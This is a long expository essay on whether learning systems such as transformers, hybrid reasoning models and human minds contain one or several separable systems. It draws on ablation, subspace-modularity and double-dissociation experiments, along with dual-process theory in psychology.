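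The second task tested whether a learner could combine what it knew. Each of 25 coloured animals had a place on a five-by-five grid, where its colour set one coordinate and its species the other. The learner studied nine animals, one full row and one full column, and had to work out where the other 16 went. A learner who knew where blue elephants and red alligators went could place a blue alligator. In the rotated version, Russin and colleagues turned the grid by 45 degrees, so changing either feature changed both coordinates.

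An earlier version of the work, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, gives the accuracy of the networks after metalearning:

| Task | What the test measured | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, rule-like | New items, weights fixed | 99.1% | 88.9% |
| Categories, rotated | New items, weights fixed | 70.9% | 62.8% |
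| Categories, rotated | Studied items, after weight training | 61.8% | 100.0% |
| Grid, rule-like | New items, weights fixed | 100.0% | 23.3% |
| Grid, rotated | New items, weights fixed | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Grid, rotated | Studied items, after weight training | 63.0% | 100.0% |

The network's errors link the two kinds of learning, so no separate component has to select which one to use. If the network solves a task from the examples in its prompt, it makes few errors, so training hardly changes its weights and the network shows the in-context profile. If in-context learning fails, the errors are large, training changes the weights a lot, and blocked training causes forgetting.

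The network's effects match the human results in direction but not in size. On the grid task, 81 per cent of people (47 of 58) generalised after blocked study and 60 per cent (36 of 60) after interleaved study. The gap was far larger for the network, which scored 100.0 and 23.3 per cent, though its scores are percentages of answers rather than of people. No one had tested people on the rotated grid, so the interleaving advantage there is a prediction.

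The match is also less striking than it looks in the table. Russin and colleagues get the full human pattern by comparing performance on new items before weight training in one version of the task with performance on studied items after weight training in the other. On the rule-like categories, the interleaved network caught up soon after weight training began, so the blocking advantage depends on when it is measured. The network's preference for blocks and rules came from metalearning, in which they had used only blocked, rule-like tasks. When they used rotated grids in metalearning instead, the network did well on rotated grids and poorly on ordinary ones, and the blocking advantage moved to the rotated version.

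That reversal supports the one-system view insofar as both profiles followed from what was familiar to the network, without special machinery for rules. But because the network can show either pattern, we can't predict which one it will show until we know its training, so $P(D \mid \text{one})$ in the odds formula is not automatically high. Ordinary language models are useful evidence here because nobody designed their training to favour blocked examples. On the rule-like grid, Llama 2 placed 93.9 per cent of new items correctly after blocked examples and 83.0 per cent after interleaved ones. GPT-3.5 scored 96.3 and 78.8 per cent, although with only 80 answers in each condition, its difference was not significant on its own. Both models did far worse on rotated grids.

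Russin and colleagues then randomly blocked the network's attention to examples in the prompt. More blocking made the network generalise worse from examples and make more errors in training. Those errors produced larger weight changes, so the network later recalled the studied items better in tests with no examples in the prompt. Similarly, people who learn while their working memory is heavily loaded learn more slowly but retain more.

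### People and transformers on the same task

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) made a closer comparison in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*. Their participants saw seven pictures and seven digits in a ring, with another picture in the centre. One picture in the ring matched the central one, and the correct digit was always three places clockwise from the match. Each picture also kept the same digit throughout training. People could therefore learn the rule, which works for new pictures, or memorise each picture's digit.

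What people learned depended on the variety of the training examples. People who saw all the pictures equally often scored 85.7 per cent on new pictures and 7.3 per cent when only memory could help, where guessing would give 10 per cent. People who saw a few pictures over and over scored 17.0 and 97.4 per cent on the same two tests. Small transformers followed the same pattern. Hardly any people or transformers learned both strategies until the experimenters mixed varied and repetitive trials. With mixed trials, 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 transformers learned both.

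These transformers had only two attention heads, one in each of two layers, followed by a classifier that produced the answer. Two heads are too few for one set to apply the rule and another to retrieve memorised digits. The network could still divide the work by storing the memorised digits in the classifier. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield traced the heads' operation in a network that had learned only the rule, so their analysis does not rule this out.

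Transformers stopped resembling people when the two kinds of trial came one after the other. Transformers that learned the rule first lost it as they memorised the repeated pictures. People who started with varied pictures did better on the rule than people who started with repeated ones, and they memorised just as well. Something in people protects the rule from later learning. Separate stores are one possible explanation, so the transformer's single set of weights is weak evidence about how many systems people have.

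### Two strategies that share a layer

The experiments so far compare profiles of behaviour, but two similar profiles could come from different internal arrangements. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each prompt contained two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character for the network to label. The characters came from 12,800 classes, with 20 drawings of each. One of the two labelled characters always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept its label throughout training.

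At first the network found the matching character in the prompt and copied its label, which is in-context learning. Later it switched to a hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. It had learned which label went with each character, but it could produce that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt. To measure how much the network relied on each strategy, they swapped the two labels in the prompt so that the strategies would give opposite answers. Copying dominated at first, the two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and then the hybrid dominated.

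In the copying strategy, first-layer heads add information about each character to the position of the label that follows it. Second-layer heads find the label whose added information matches the character being classified, and copy that label to the output. In the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads make each position attend to itself instead. Singh and colleagues believe that these heads convert each label into a typical version of its character, although they could not verify this directly. The second-layer heads match and copy as before.

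They tested this account by putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the network. This hardly changed the network's behaviour at any point after the initial stage of learning, so a second layer from the hybrid period could support the copying strategy. When they instead froze the first layer partway through training, the network kept the mix of strategies it had at that point. The first layer therefore determined the mix of strategies, and both strategies could use the same second layer.

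Ablations of the trained network support the same conclusion. Cutting the direct route from the first layer to the output lowered accuracy only from 98.7 to 98.5 per cent. But removing the first layer's contribution to what the second-layer heads match against lowered it to 57.5 per cent, and removing its contribution to what those heads copy lowered it to 59.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

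Sharing a layer also helped the network learn. A new network learned very slowly when labels changed from prompt to prompt, so that only copying could work. It learned quickly when it was given the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. That network's earlier copying phase might have explained the benefit, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with second layers from networks trained only on prompts that copying could not solve. Layers taken after roughly 10 million to 32 million training sequences still helped, but later ones did not, probably because they had become too specialised. So a part that two strategies can share at one stage of training may be useless to one of them later.

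Singh and colleagues condensed this mixture of cooperation and competition, which they call coopetition, into a small mathematical model. Training adjusts four lists of numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, towards target values marked with stars, so as to minimise

$$\big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

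The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the others, so a strategy works only when all its parts are in place. Copying needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the hybrid needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The first two terms are multiplied together, so success at either strategy reduces the total. A positive $\mu$ makes copying slightly worse in the long run, and the last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. Singh and colleagues gave $d$ 160 numbers and the other lists 20 each, which made the hybrid slower to learn. In simulation, copying rose and then faded, as it had in the transformer.

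If $\mu$ is zero, copying should survive, because it is faster to learn and no longer worse. They approximated this case by making the matching character in the prompt identical to the one the network had to label, so the network no longer had to match two different drawings. Copying then persisted. It also showed no sign of fading when they made the same change in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs.

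### How far the inference goes

These experiments refute the claim that two learning profiles require two systems built in from the start. Every network began as an ordinary transformer, with no part reserved for rules or habits. This supports Mugg's argument by showing that a one-system explanation can work in detail.

The trained networks may still have had separable parts. In the model that Singh and colleagues propose, each strategy has a part of its own, $a$ or $d$, so one could argue, on Sherry and Schacter's weak view, that there are two systems that share $b$ and $c$. In the actual transformer, however, the same first-layer heads changed from one role to the other, which looks more like one mechanism with two settings. A stricter test would be to damage those heads while both strategies are present and see whether either strategy can fail alone. The weight swaps show which layer sets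 the balance between the strategies, but they don't test this.

The attention experiment by Russin and colleagues leaves the same gap. Blocking attention to the examples impaired one kind of learning and improved retention from the other. This resembles half of a double dissociation, but the experiment withheld information from the network rather than removing a part dedicated to in-context learning. Russin and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out a division in people, and suggest that in-context learning may be concentrated in the prefrontal cortex, which is good at holding information over time.

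These strategies also differ from the two modes of a hybrid model. In-weight learning requires software outside the network to calculate errors and change the weights, which doesn't happen while the model answers a user in either thinking mode or direct-answer mode. Both modes draw on facts stored in the weights during training and can use examples in the prompt. The first-layer heads also took millions of training sequences to change roles, whereas a hybrid model changes modes when it reads a tag. The small networks therefore show how one set of parts can support two strategies, but not whether a particular hybrid model works that way.

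Park and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's two circuits overlap. This is more direct evidence because it comes from a finished hybrid model, but heads that both modes use might still function differently in each.

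## The case that the count depends on the level of description

Park and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's two modes by attention head. Comparing them by neuron, or by direction in the residual stream, might divide the same network differently, and both results could be correct. On the third view, a network has parts only relative to a choice of what counts as a part, so the number of systems is undefined until someone makes that choice. Recent experiments make this idea precise by showing that, in some networks, two functions can't be separated by neuron but can be separated by subspace.

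### Rooms, cubicles and near-decomposability

Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that systems made of parts within parts are nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions among their subsystems are much weaker than those inside each one, but not negligible. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others. Simon illustrates this with heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building.

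A small version of the building shows why this is a matter of degree. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Cubicles 1 and 2 share one room, cubicles 3 and 4 share the other, and a thick wall separates 1 from 3 and 2 from 4. If heat crosses the partitions at rate $w$ and the wall at rate $\varepsilon$, the temperature of cubicle 1 follows

$$\frac{dT_1}{dt} = w\,(T_2 - T_1) + \varepsilon\,(T_3 - T_1),$$

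and the other three follow matching equations. Temperature differences within a room shrink at a rate of at least $2w$, while the difference between the rooms' averages shrinks at a rate of $2\varepsilon$. If $w$ is 100 times $\varepsilon$, each room settles to a single temperature long before the two rooms agree, and an engineer loses little by treating the building as two parts. If $w$ is only twice $\varepsilon$, that is a poor approximation. No ratio in between marks the point at which the rooms become separate systems.

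The count also depends on the variables used to describe the system. The engineer could instead describe the building by its average temperature, the difference between the rooms, the sum of the two within-room differences and the gap between those two differences. Each of these four quantities changes independently of the other three. The building therefore has two nearly independent parts when divided into rooms, but four fully independent parts when described by these quantities. Both descriptions are accurate, although only the division into rooms follows physical walls.

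Simon also gave a reason to expect nearly decomposable systems. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts and often have to stop to answer the telephone. Tempus has to start again after every interruption. Hora builds 111 subassemblies of ten pieces each, so an interruption undoes very little of his work. Simon concluded that complex things evolve faster when they pass through stable intermediate forms. Networks don't have Tempus's problem, because training changes the weights slightly at each step and keeps the result. The parable therefore gives less reason to expect near-decomposability in a language model than in an animal.

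### What kind of thing a functional part is

Psychologists who speak of Type 1 and Type 2 processing identify parts of the mind by what those parts do, because there are no physical boundaries to go by. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf distinguishes three ways of making such divisions, which differ in how far the parts must correspond to something real.

In abstraction, the modeller leaves out detail but still tries to capture how real mechanisms operate. Brain imaging offers some support for treating the two types as abstractions in this sense, but the correlations are too loose for the types to serve as sketches of two mechanisms. Automatic behaviour tends to go with activity in the default mode network, and controlled behaviour with activity in the executive networks. However, parts of the default mode network are also active in goal-directed reasoning, and the executive networks cover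 many regions with quite different functions.

In fictionalization, the modeller knowingly adds a part that corresponds to nothing in the system, because the model would not work without it. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who popularized System 1 and System 2, came close to this when he offered them as description rather than explanation. Most dual-process theorists want more than a description, since something real presumably happens when a person reasons through a problem.

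Reification is an intermediate position, in which the modeller treats a diverse collection of components, spread throughout the system, as one stable object. This description fits Type 1 and Type 2 best, but it weakens the case for exactly two types. If the types don't have to match mechanisms, a psychologist could divide the same brain into any number of them, depending on what she wants to explain.

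Claims about hybrid models vary in the same way. Researchers who trace a circuit of attention heads aim at abstraction, because they name particular parts and can test them by ablation. The "reasoning" that Yang and colleagues measured by subtracting one accuracy from another is closer to a reification, because it is calculated from the whole network's scores and need not correspond to any component.

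### A dispute that behaviour may not settle

Dual-process theorists hold that intuition and deliberation differ in kind, while single-process theorists hold that they differ in degree. In *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021), the psychologist Wim De Neys argues that there is currently no good evidence for deciding between them. Since demand on working memory comes in degrees, a dual-process theorist has to choose a threshold above which processing counts as deliberation (Type 2), then explain why crossing it makes a difference in kind. De Neys compares choosing between the models to choosing between religions, and adds that even a settled answer would be irrelevant for psychologists.

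Dewey replied in a commentary that the debate looks fruitless because people ask whether the properties of the two types differ enough. She would ask instead whether thought processes implement one or two types of algorithm. She thinks this question matters as much to psychology as whether the brain's dorsal and ventral visual streams do the same type of processing. In *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models*, De Neys doubts that the new framing will settle anything. The test he discusses is whether people allocate extra resources to a problem in a discrete step or continuously.

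Much research can proceed without settling how many systems there are. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticises the assumption that people cannot reach some answers by intuition. Suppose a player wins a prize by drawing a red marble, either from a tray with 1 red marble among 10 or from a tray with 9 among 100. The small tray gives a better chance of winning, 10 per cent against 9, but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. On the traditional account, choosing the small tray requires deliberation, so hurrying people or occupying their memory should make them do worse. De Neys reports that recent studies and large replications have often failed to find such effects in logical, moral and social reasoning, and that any effect seems to be very small. In one analysis of many experiments, limiting deliberation increased cooperative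 choices by an average of 3.1 per cent.

This weakens some of the evidence Evans and Stanovich rely on, but De Neys does not conclude that single-process theories are right. His criticism applies equally to both kinds of model, because proponents of either must explain which answers intuition can produce and what makes a person stop and think.

His pessimism about the count concerns people, whose reasoning psychologists observe mostly from outside. In a neural network, researchers can pick a kind of part, damage it and measure what happens. This lets them settle, at least in principle, how many parts of that kind there are, but not which kind to pick.

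### Two neurons and two functions

A network with two neurons is enough to show how this choice changes the count. Suppose the network has to carry two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and its neurons hold

$$n_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

One later part of the network needs $a$ and recovers it as $(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt2$, while another needs $b$ and recovers it as $(n_1-n_2)/\sqrt2$. FM stereo works similarly. The station sends the sum and difference of the left and right channels, and the receiver recombines them.

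Let $a$ be 3 and $b$ be 1, so that the neurons hold about 2.83 and 1.41. If a researcher sets the first neuron to zero, the recovered $a$ falls from 3 to 1 and the recovered $b$ from 1 to −1. If she sets only the second to zero, both come out as 2. Deleting either neuron harms both functions, so if she judged by neurons, she would conclude that the two functions share a single system.

Now she rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so the new coordinates are $b = (n_1-n_2)/\sqrt2$ and $a = (n_1+n_2)/\sqrt2$. She sets $a$ to zero and rotates back, which leaves the neurons at 0.71 and −0.71. The recovered $b$ is still 1. This deletion changed both neurons but harmed only one function, so the network has two parts at the level of directions.

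However, the level at which parts appear depends on which functions the researcher asks about, as well as on the network, so the rotated description is not the true one in general. If the later parts of the network used the sum and difference of $a$ and $b$, the neurons would separate these functions perfectly and the rotated axes would mix them.

Rotating the axes can also fail to separate two variables. Suppose two neurons have activities $n_1 = a+b$ and $n_2 = b$. A change in $a$ moves the activity along the first axis, and a change in $b$ moves it along a diagonal 45 degrees away. Rotated axes stay at right angles, so no rotation can align them with both directions. The skewed coordinates $n_1-n_2$ and $n_2$ separate $a$ from $b$.

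A transformer's architecture partly indicates which description is natural. Each neuron in an MLP applies a nonlinear function to its own input, which gives single neurons a special status. Individual numbers in the residual stream lack this status because layers read and write them through weighted sums, apart from some rescaling. A direction that spans thousands of these numbers is therefore as good a candidate for a part as any one of them.

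### A hierarchy of maps

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this idea into a test. They take the list of $D$ activations $h$ at some point in a network and look for a matrix $Q$ that rewrites it in three blocks:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

The first block should serve function A and the second function B. The third is the residual subspace, which holds whatever else the activations carry. Without it, $Q$ would have to discard that information or push it into the other blocks. Saha and colleagues search for $Q$ within three families of maps:

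| Family | What the map can do | What it separates in the two-neuron examples |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Sort the neurons into groups | The sum and difference of $a$ and $b$, in the first example |
| Orthogonal | Also rotate the axes, keeping all lengths and angles | $a$ and $b$, in the first example |
| Bounded invertible | Also stretch and skew the axes, up to a limit | $a$ and $b$, in the second example |

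The limit applies to a map's condition number, which is the most it stretches any direction divided by the least. The condition number is 1 for a rotation and about 2.6 for the skewed coordinates above. Without a limit, a map could separate two nearly identical directions by magnifying the small difference between them.

The families are nested, since every permutation is an orthogonal map and every orthogonal map is invertible. Two functions that separate under one family therefore also separate under any looser one. The strictest family under which they separate shows how the network arranges them.

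### Scoring a separation

Saha and colleagues applied the hierarchy to small recurrent networks, which update one list of activations at each time step of a trial. Each network had 256 units and had learned 11 tasks. Two of these tasks, Anti and DM1, have no computation in common. In Anti the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1 it reports the stronger of two stimuli. The researchers trained $Q$ together with two simple readouts, so that each block alone would contain enough information for its own task. They then ran the network on new trials, and at every time step they applied $Q$, set one block to zero, converted back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue.

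They summarise the damage in a double dissociation index (DDI):

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\{0,\; \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\}.$$

Here $s_A$ is the drop in task A's accuracy after ablating A's own subspace, and $c_A$ is the drop after ablating B's. The corresponding drops for task B are $s_B$ and $c_B$. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops ($s_A$ and $s_B$) minus the larger of the two unintended ones ($c_A$ and $c_B$). It is 0 if only one task loses accuracy, and also if both lose the same amount, as when Park and colleagues' ablation reduced every score of their smaller model to zero.

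A second set of networks receives moving coloured stimuli and a context signal indicating whether to report the motion or the colour. Across ten networks, accuracy was 87.2 per cent on both tasks. Ablating the motion subspace reduced it to 50.8 per cent for motion and 83.6 for colour, and ablating the colour subspace reduced it to 84.6 for motion and 55.8 for colour. The intended losses are 0.364 and 0.314, and the unintended ones 0.026 and 0.036, so these averages give a DDI of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The scale runs to 1, but guessing scores 50 per cent on these tasks, so even if each ablation reduced its intended task to guesswork and left the other unharmed, the DDI would reach only about 0.37.

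The results for Anti and DM1 depended on the activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input. Softplus stays near zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones, whereas tanh gives values between −1 and 1.

| Level of description | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by how far they specialise | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned permutation | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
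| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of units varied much more in one task than in the other, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks, perhaps because a softplus unit can switch off almost completely during one task. Earlier researchers had concluded that tanh networks of this kind lack modules. Saha and colleagues agree at the level of units, but the same networks contain two parts that researchers can damage separately if a subspace counts as a part.

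A DDI is only a lower bound on how well two functions can be separated. Every orthogonal map is invertible, so the best invertible map must score at least as high as the best orthogonal one. In the softplus networks, however, the learned invertible map scored 0.70 and the orthogonal map 0.73, so the search evidently missed the best invertible map. Saha and colleagues chose among candidates with a proxy that summed the intended losses, which can favor a map that causes more collateral damage. The 0.00 for tanh units also understates the best possible separation, since the learned permutation found a slightly better grouping of the same units.

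The activation function does not determine the level by itself. The motion and colour networks also used tanh, but neither units nor rotations produced a DDI much above zero in them; only the skewed maps did. Locating the information is not enough to determine the level either, because a network can carry information along a direction without depending on it. In these networks, one direction predicted the strength of the motion well ($R^2 = 0.77$) and another did the same for colour, but deleting either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

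Ablating the residual subspace reduced performance on both tasks to about 72 per cent. The motion and colour networks therefore consist of two separable parts and a remainder that both tasks use, which is broadly consistent with Sherry and Schacter's weak view of separate systems.

### When one task contains the other

Saha and colleagues also tried pairs of tasks that overlap. DlyDM1 is the same comparison as DM1 with a delay between the two stimuli, so the network has to do everything DM1 requires and also remember the earlier stimulus. CtxDM1 adds stimuli that the network has to ignore. Even when they took the best result from all the invertible maps they tested, the DDI for these pairs was at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

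Hybrid models may resemble the overlapping pairs more than the separate one. If extended reasoning is built from many small direct answers, it contains direct answering in the way that DlyDM1 contains DM1, so the DDI would be near zero at every level of description. This would be true even if a distinct part organised those answers and a researcher could remove it without affecting direct answering, because the index requires a double dissociation, in which each task can be impaired without the other.

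### Content, style, grammar and meaning

For larger networks, Saha and colleagues relied on a weaker test. In vision models, they looked for one subspace for an image's content and another for its style. They redrew each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. They trained $Q$ so that versions of the same scene lay close together in one block and images in the same style lay close together in the other. They then tested it by retrieving a new image's nearest neighbours in each block and counting how many shared its content or its style.

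In Swin Base, a vision transformer, same-style images appeared 16.1 times as often among neighbours in the style subspace as in the content subspace under invertible maps. Same-content images appeared 5.3 times as often in the content subspace as in the style subspace. Orthogonal maps gave ratios of 7.2 and 2.6, and permutations gave ratios of about 1, meaning no separation. The ResNet family of vision models was an exception, with poor style retrieval under every kind of map.

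In GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights, an invertible map largely separated grammar from meaning, while permutations did not separate them at all. A sentence about whales breathing through blowholes matches one about artists painting through brushes in grammar, while a paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the form. Under the invertible map, searches in the meaning subspace returned grammatical matches only about 5 per cent as often as searches in the grammar subspace, and searches in the grammar subspace returned paraphrases about 21 per cent as often as searches in the meaning subspace.

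Although the abstract describes these results as dissociations under subspace ablation, the evidence for vision and language comes mainly from retrieval. Retrieval shows that a researcher can sort the information in a network's activations into two blocks, but not that the network would still write grammatical sentences after losing the meaning subspace. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this and name behavioural tests as a natural next step. Until someone runs them, only the recurrent networks provide evidence of parts that can fail separately.

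The same issue of level arises for brains. Researchers who examined the human language network voxel by voxel (a voxel is the smallest unit of a brain scan) did not find reliable separation between grammar and word meaning, but the two could still be separate at another level. Neuropsychologists depend on injuries, which destroy places in the brain rather than directions in its activity, so cases like Tulving's patient KC can reveal only systems that have a location.

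### One router, two uses of a value

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) report that language models keep track of context using both shared and separate parts of the same network. They gave models short texts in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, somebody's belief, a dream, the past or a hypothetical situation. Linguists call such contexts mental spaces. The researchers wanted to know whether a model has a separate mechanism for each one.

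The researchers looked for a router, a subspace that selects which context's value the model reads out. They used Distributed Alignment Search, which resembles activation patching but copies only the part of the activations in a chosen subspace. Training adjusts the subspace, with the model's weights fixed, until the copying changes the answer from one context's colour to the other's. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying along a random direction changed 58 per cent of answers, a high baseline. Copying along one learned direction changed 88 per cent, and copying along four together changed all of them.

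They then used a subspace trained on one kind of context to control the others. They scored the result as

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{F_{\text{other}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{own}} - F_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $F$ is the share of answers changed: on other kinds of context, with a random subspace, and on the subspace's own kind. Transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism, so two of the three models passed narrowly, and single runs of both fell below the bar.

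The count appeared different with simpler tools. When the researchers steered the model with a direction computed from average activations, each kind of context seemed to need its own direction, and directions taken from other kinds worked much less well. The same model therefore appeared to have many routers if a router had to be a single hand-built direction, but only one if a router could be a learned subspace with several dimensions. The researchers give more weight to the learned subspace because hand-built steering did no better than random directions of the same size.

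Another experiment found two parts where one might expect only one. The prompt gave an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to change the colour the model reported and another to change the person it chose.

| Subspace trained on | Model | Reported colour changed | Chosen person changed |
|---|---|---|---|
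| Colour report | Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 0% |
| Choice of person | Qwen2.5-3B | 32% | 100% |
| Colour report | Falcon3-3B | 100% | 49% |
| Choice of person | Falcon3-3B | 29% | 100% |

In Qwen2.5-3B, Steele and colleagues could change the colour that the model reported without changing the colour to which it applied the rule. The separation is fairly clean, although intervening on the second subspace also changed almost a third of the colour reports. It is not clean in Falcon3, where intervening on the reporting subspace also changed half of the choices. Putting these percentages into the DDI formula in place of accuracy losses gives 0.68 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.51 for Falcon3. Steele and colleagues also point out that the angles between the two subspaces are wide in both models. This is weaker evidence, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close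 to perpendicular.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and Pythia was excluded because it could not follow the rule well enough. "Reasoning" here means applying one rule without writing out any steps, so the result does not show that a hybrid model's thinking mode has its own subspace. It does show that a single count can mislead, because one router serves many kinds of context, while reporting a colour and using it depend on different subspaces.

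The count also depends on the position in the text. In a further experiment on larger models, Steele and colleagues compared a person's past and current beliefs. At the token that holds the value, a subspace trained on one belief controlled the other almost as well. At the token where the question selects a belief, each belief had its own router, which had no effect on the other belief.

### Can a flexible map manufacture the parts?

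All of these results depend on searching for a favourable description, and a sufficiently flexible search might find two parts in anything. Suppose two neurons hold the inputs $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and a later layer works out whether they differ. An unrestricted map can relabel the four possible states of these neurons so that one coordinate records "same" or "different" and the other gives $q$. If a researcher changes the first coordinate from "same" to "different" and converts back, $p$ flips and the network outputs "different". The test therefore appears to find a component that compares the inputs at this layer, although the map made the comparison and the network does so only in the later layer.

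*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel, 2025) argues, in Steele and colleagues' summary, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if there are no restrictions on the map between them. If an explanation passes a test that allows any map, rival explanations would pass it too.

Allowing only linear maps blocks the trick with $p$ and $q$, since no weighted sum of two inputs indicates whether they differ. Steele and colleagues use only linear subspaces, compare them with random ones, and argue that a subspace that merely fit its training data would not transfer to other contexts. This last argument is persuasive for the router but weaker for the split between reporting and reasoning, where they trained each subspace to produce the same change they tested it for.

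Saha and colleagues ran more extensive controls. For each learned map in the motion and colour networks, they built 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts in other directions. They also trained maps on shuffled answers. The real maps had an average DDI of 0.261, the random ones 0.0009 and the shuffled ones 0.010. In Swin Base, random content and style labels brought every selectivity ratio close to 1. The researchers also tested a separation that should be impossible. Using images of handwritten digits in many styles, they tried to separate each image's exact content from its digit category, which the content determines. The method failed to do this but still separated content from style in the same images.

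These controls make it unlikely that the maps created the divisions. The bound on stretching remains a worry, because some of the vision maps had condition numbers around 10,000, meaning they magnified certain directions thousands of times more than others. Retrieval depends on distances, so such a map can make a tiny variation in the activations determine which images count as neighbours. Saha and colleagues reply that separation also succeeded with much lower condition numbers.

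A deeper limitation is that the method cannot determine how many systems there are. It always looks for two functional blocks and a remainder, because the researcher supplies two functions. It can show that the two functions do not separate, but it cannot detect a third, and Saha and colleagues leave divisions into more than two for future work. A researcher who supplied a different pair of functions for the same activations might find a different pair of subspaces. Both findings could be true, but together they would not establish the number of systems.

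A count that depends on the level of description can still be wrong. Once someone has specified the functions, the kind of part and the permitted maps, the network either separates into such parts or it doesn't, and the overlapping tasks and shuffled labels show that it can fail to. Because the families are nested, a thorough failure with invertible maps would count against separate parts at all three levels, whereas a failure at the level of heads or neurons leaves open whether the network separates into subspaces.

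Park and colleagues' failure to find thinking-specific heads in Qwen3-8B is of the first sort. To extend the test to subspaces, a researcher could copy the design used for content and style, comparing pairs that have the same question under different control tags with pairs that have different questions under the same tag. Retrieval would almost certainly succeed because the tag is part of the text and affects the activations, but this wouldn't show which parts of the network do the reasoning. To find that out, the researcher would have to ablate each subspace and measure accuracy in both modes. She should also report all four accuracy losses separately, because a DDI of zero could mean either that the modes share everything or that thinking mode uses everything direct answering uses plus a part of its own.

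## Whether damage can separate the two functions

Neuropsychologists study patients with brain injuries to find out which abilities can fail separately, and researchers can do the same with a language model by ablating parts of it. Models are easier to study because the researcher chooses the damage and can undo it. But inferring separate systems from the effects of damage has the same weaknesses in both cases.

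### Why one dissociation is weak evidence

Suppose two tasks draw on the same resource. Task A needs 80 per cent of it and task B needs 40. Damage that leaves 60 per cent impairs A and spares B because A is more demanding. The system has no part dedicated to A, though the result looks as if one had been lost.

Extended reasoning could easily be task A in a hybrid model, because small errors accumulate. If a solution takes $n$ steps, each correct with probability $p$, and the model never corrects a mistake, the whole solution is correct with probability $p^n$. Say an ablation lowers $p$ from 0.999 to 0.99. A direct answer that takes a single step hardly suffers, but the chance of completing 100 steps correctly falls from

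$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

The ablation would seem to have hit a reasoning system, even though the damaged part did the same job in both modes.

Shared damage can also produce the opposite result, because thinking mode lets a model try a problem more than once. Suppose an ablated model gets a multiplication right 70 per cent of the time. If it works out the product nine times and accepts the majority answer, it will be right about 90 per cent of the time, provided its errors are independent. Direct answering would then look impaired and extended reasoning largely spared. A dissociation in either direction is therefore weak evidence for separate systems unless damage to a shared part has been ruled out.

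### What a second lesion adds

A double dissociation rules out the simplest explanation of this kind, in which both tasks depend on a single resource. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the amounts of the resource that two lesions leave intact, and assume that having more of it never lowers a score. If lesion 1 lowers the score on task A more than lesion 2 does, then $r_1 < r_2$. If lesion 2 lowers the score on task B more than lesion 1 does, then $r_2 < r_1$. These inequalities can't both be true. Saha and colleagues' DDI is positive only when both lesion effects occur.

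The comparison has to be between lesions on the same task. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, warns about a weaker pattern that looks similar, as in these invented scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 90% | 70% |
| Patient B, severe damage | 20% | 40% |

If patient A seems to have a problem with task 2 and patient B with task 1, but A does better than B on both tasks, they may have lost different amounts of the same resource. This requires only that scores on task 1 start higher and fall faster as damage increases. Bullinaria calls such a pattern a resource artefact. In a strong double dissociation, by contrast, A does better than B on one task and worse on the other.

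### Double dissociations without the expected systems

Even a strong double dissociation can wrongly suggest that two functions depend on separate systems. Some people with brain injuries have more trouble reading abstract words, such as "truth", and others have more trouble with concrete ones, such as "table". A patient known as CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while another, PW, read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones. This difference does not prove that the brain has a separate part for each kind of word.

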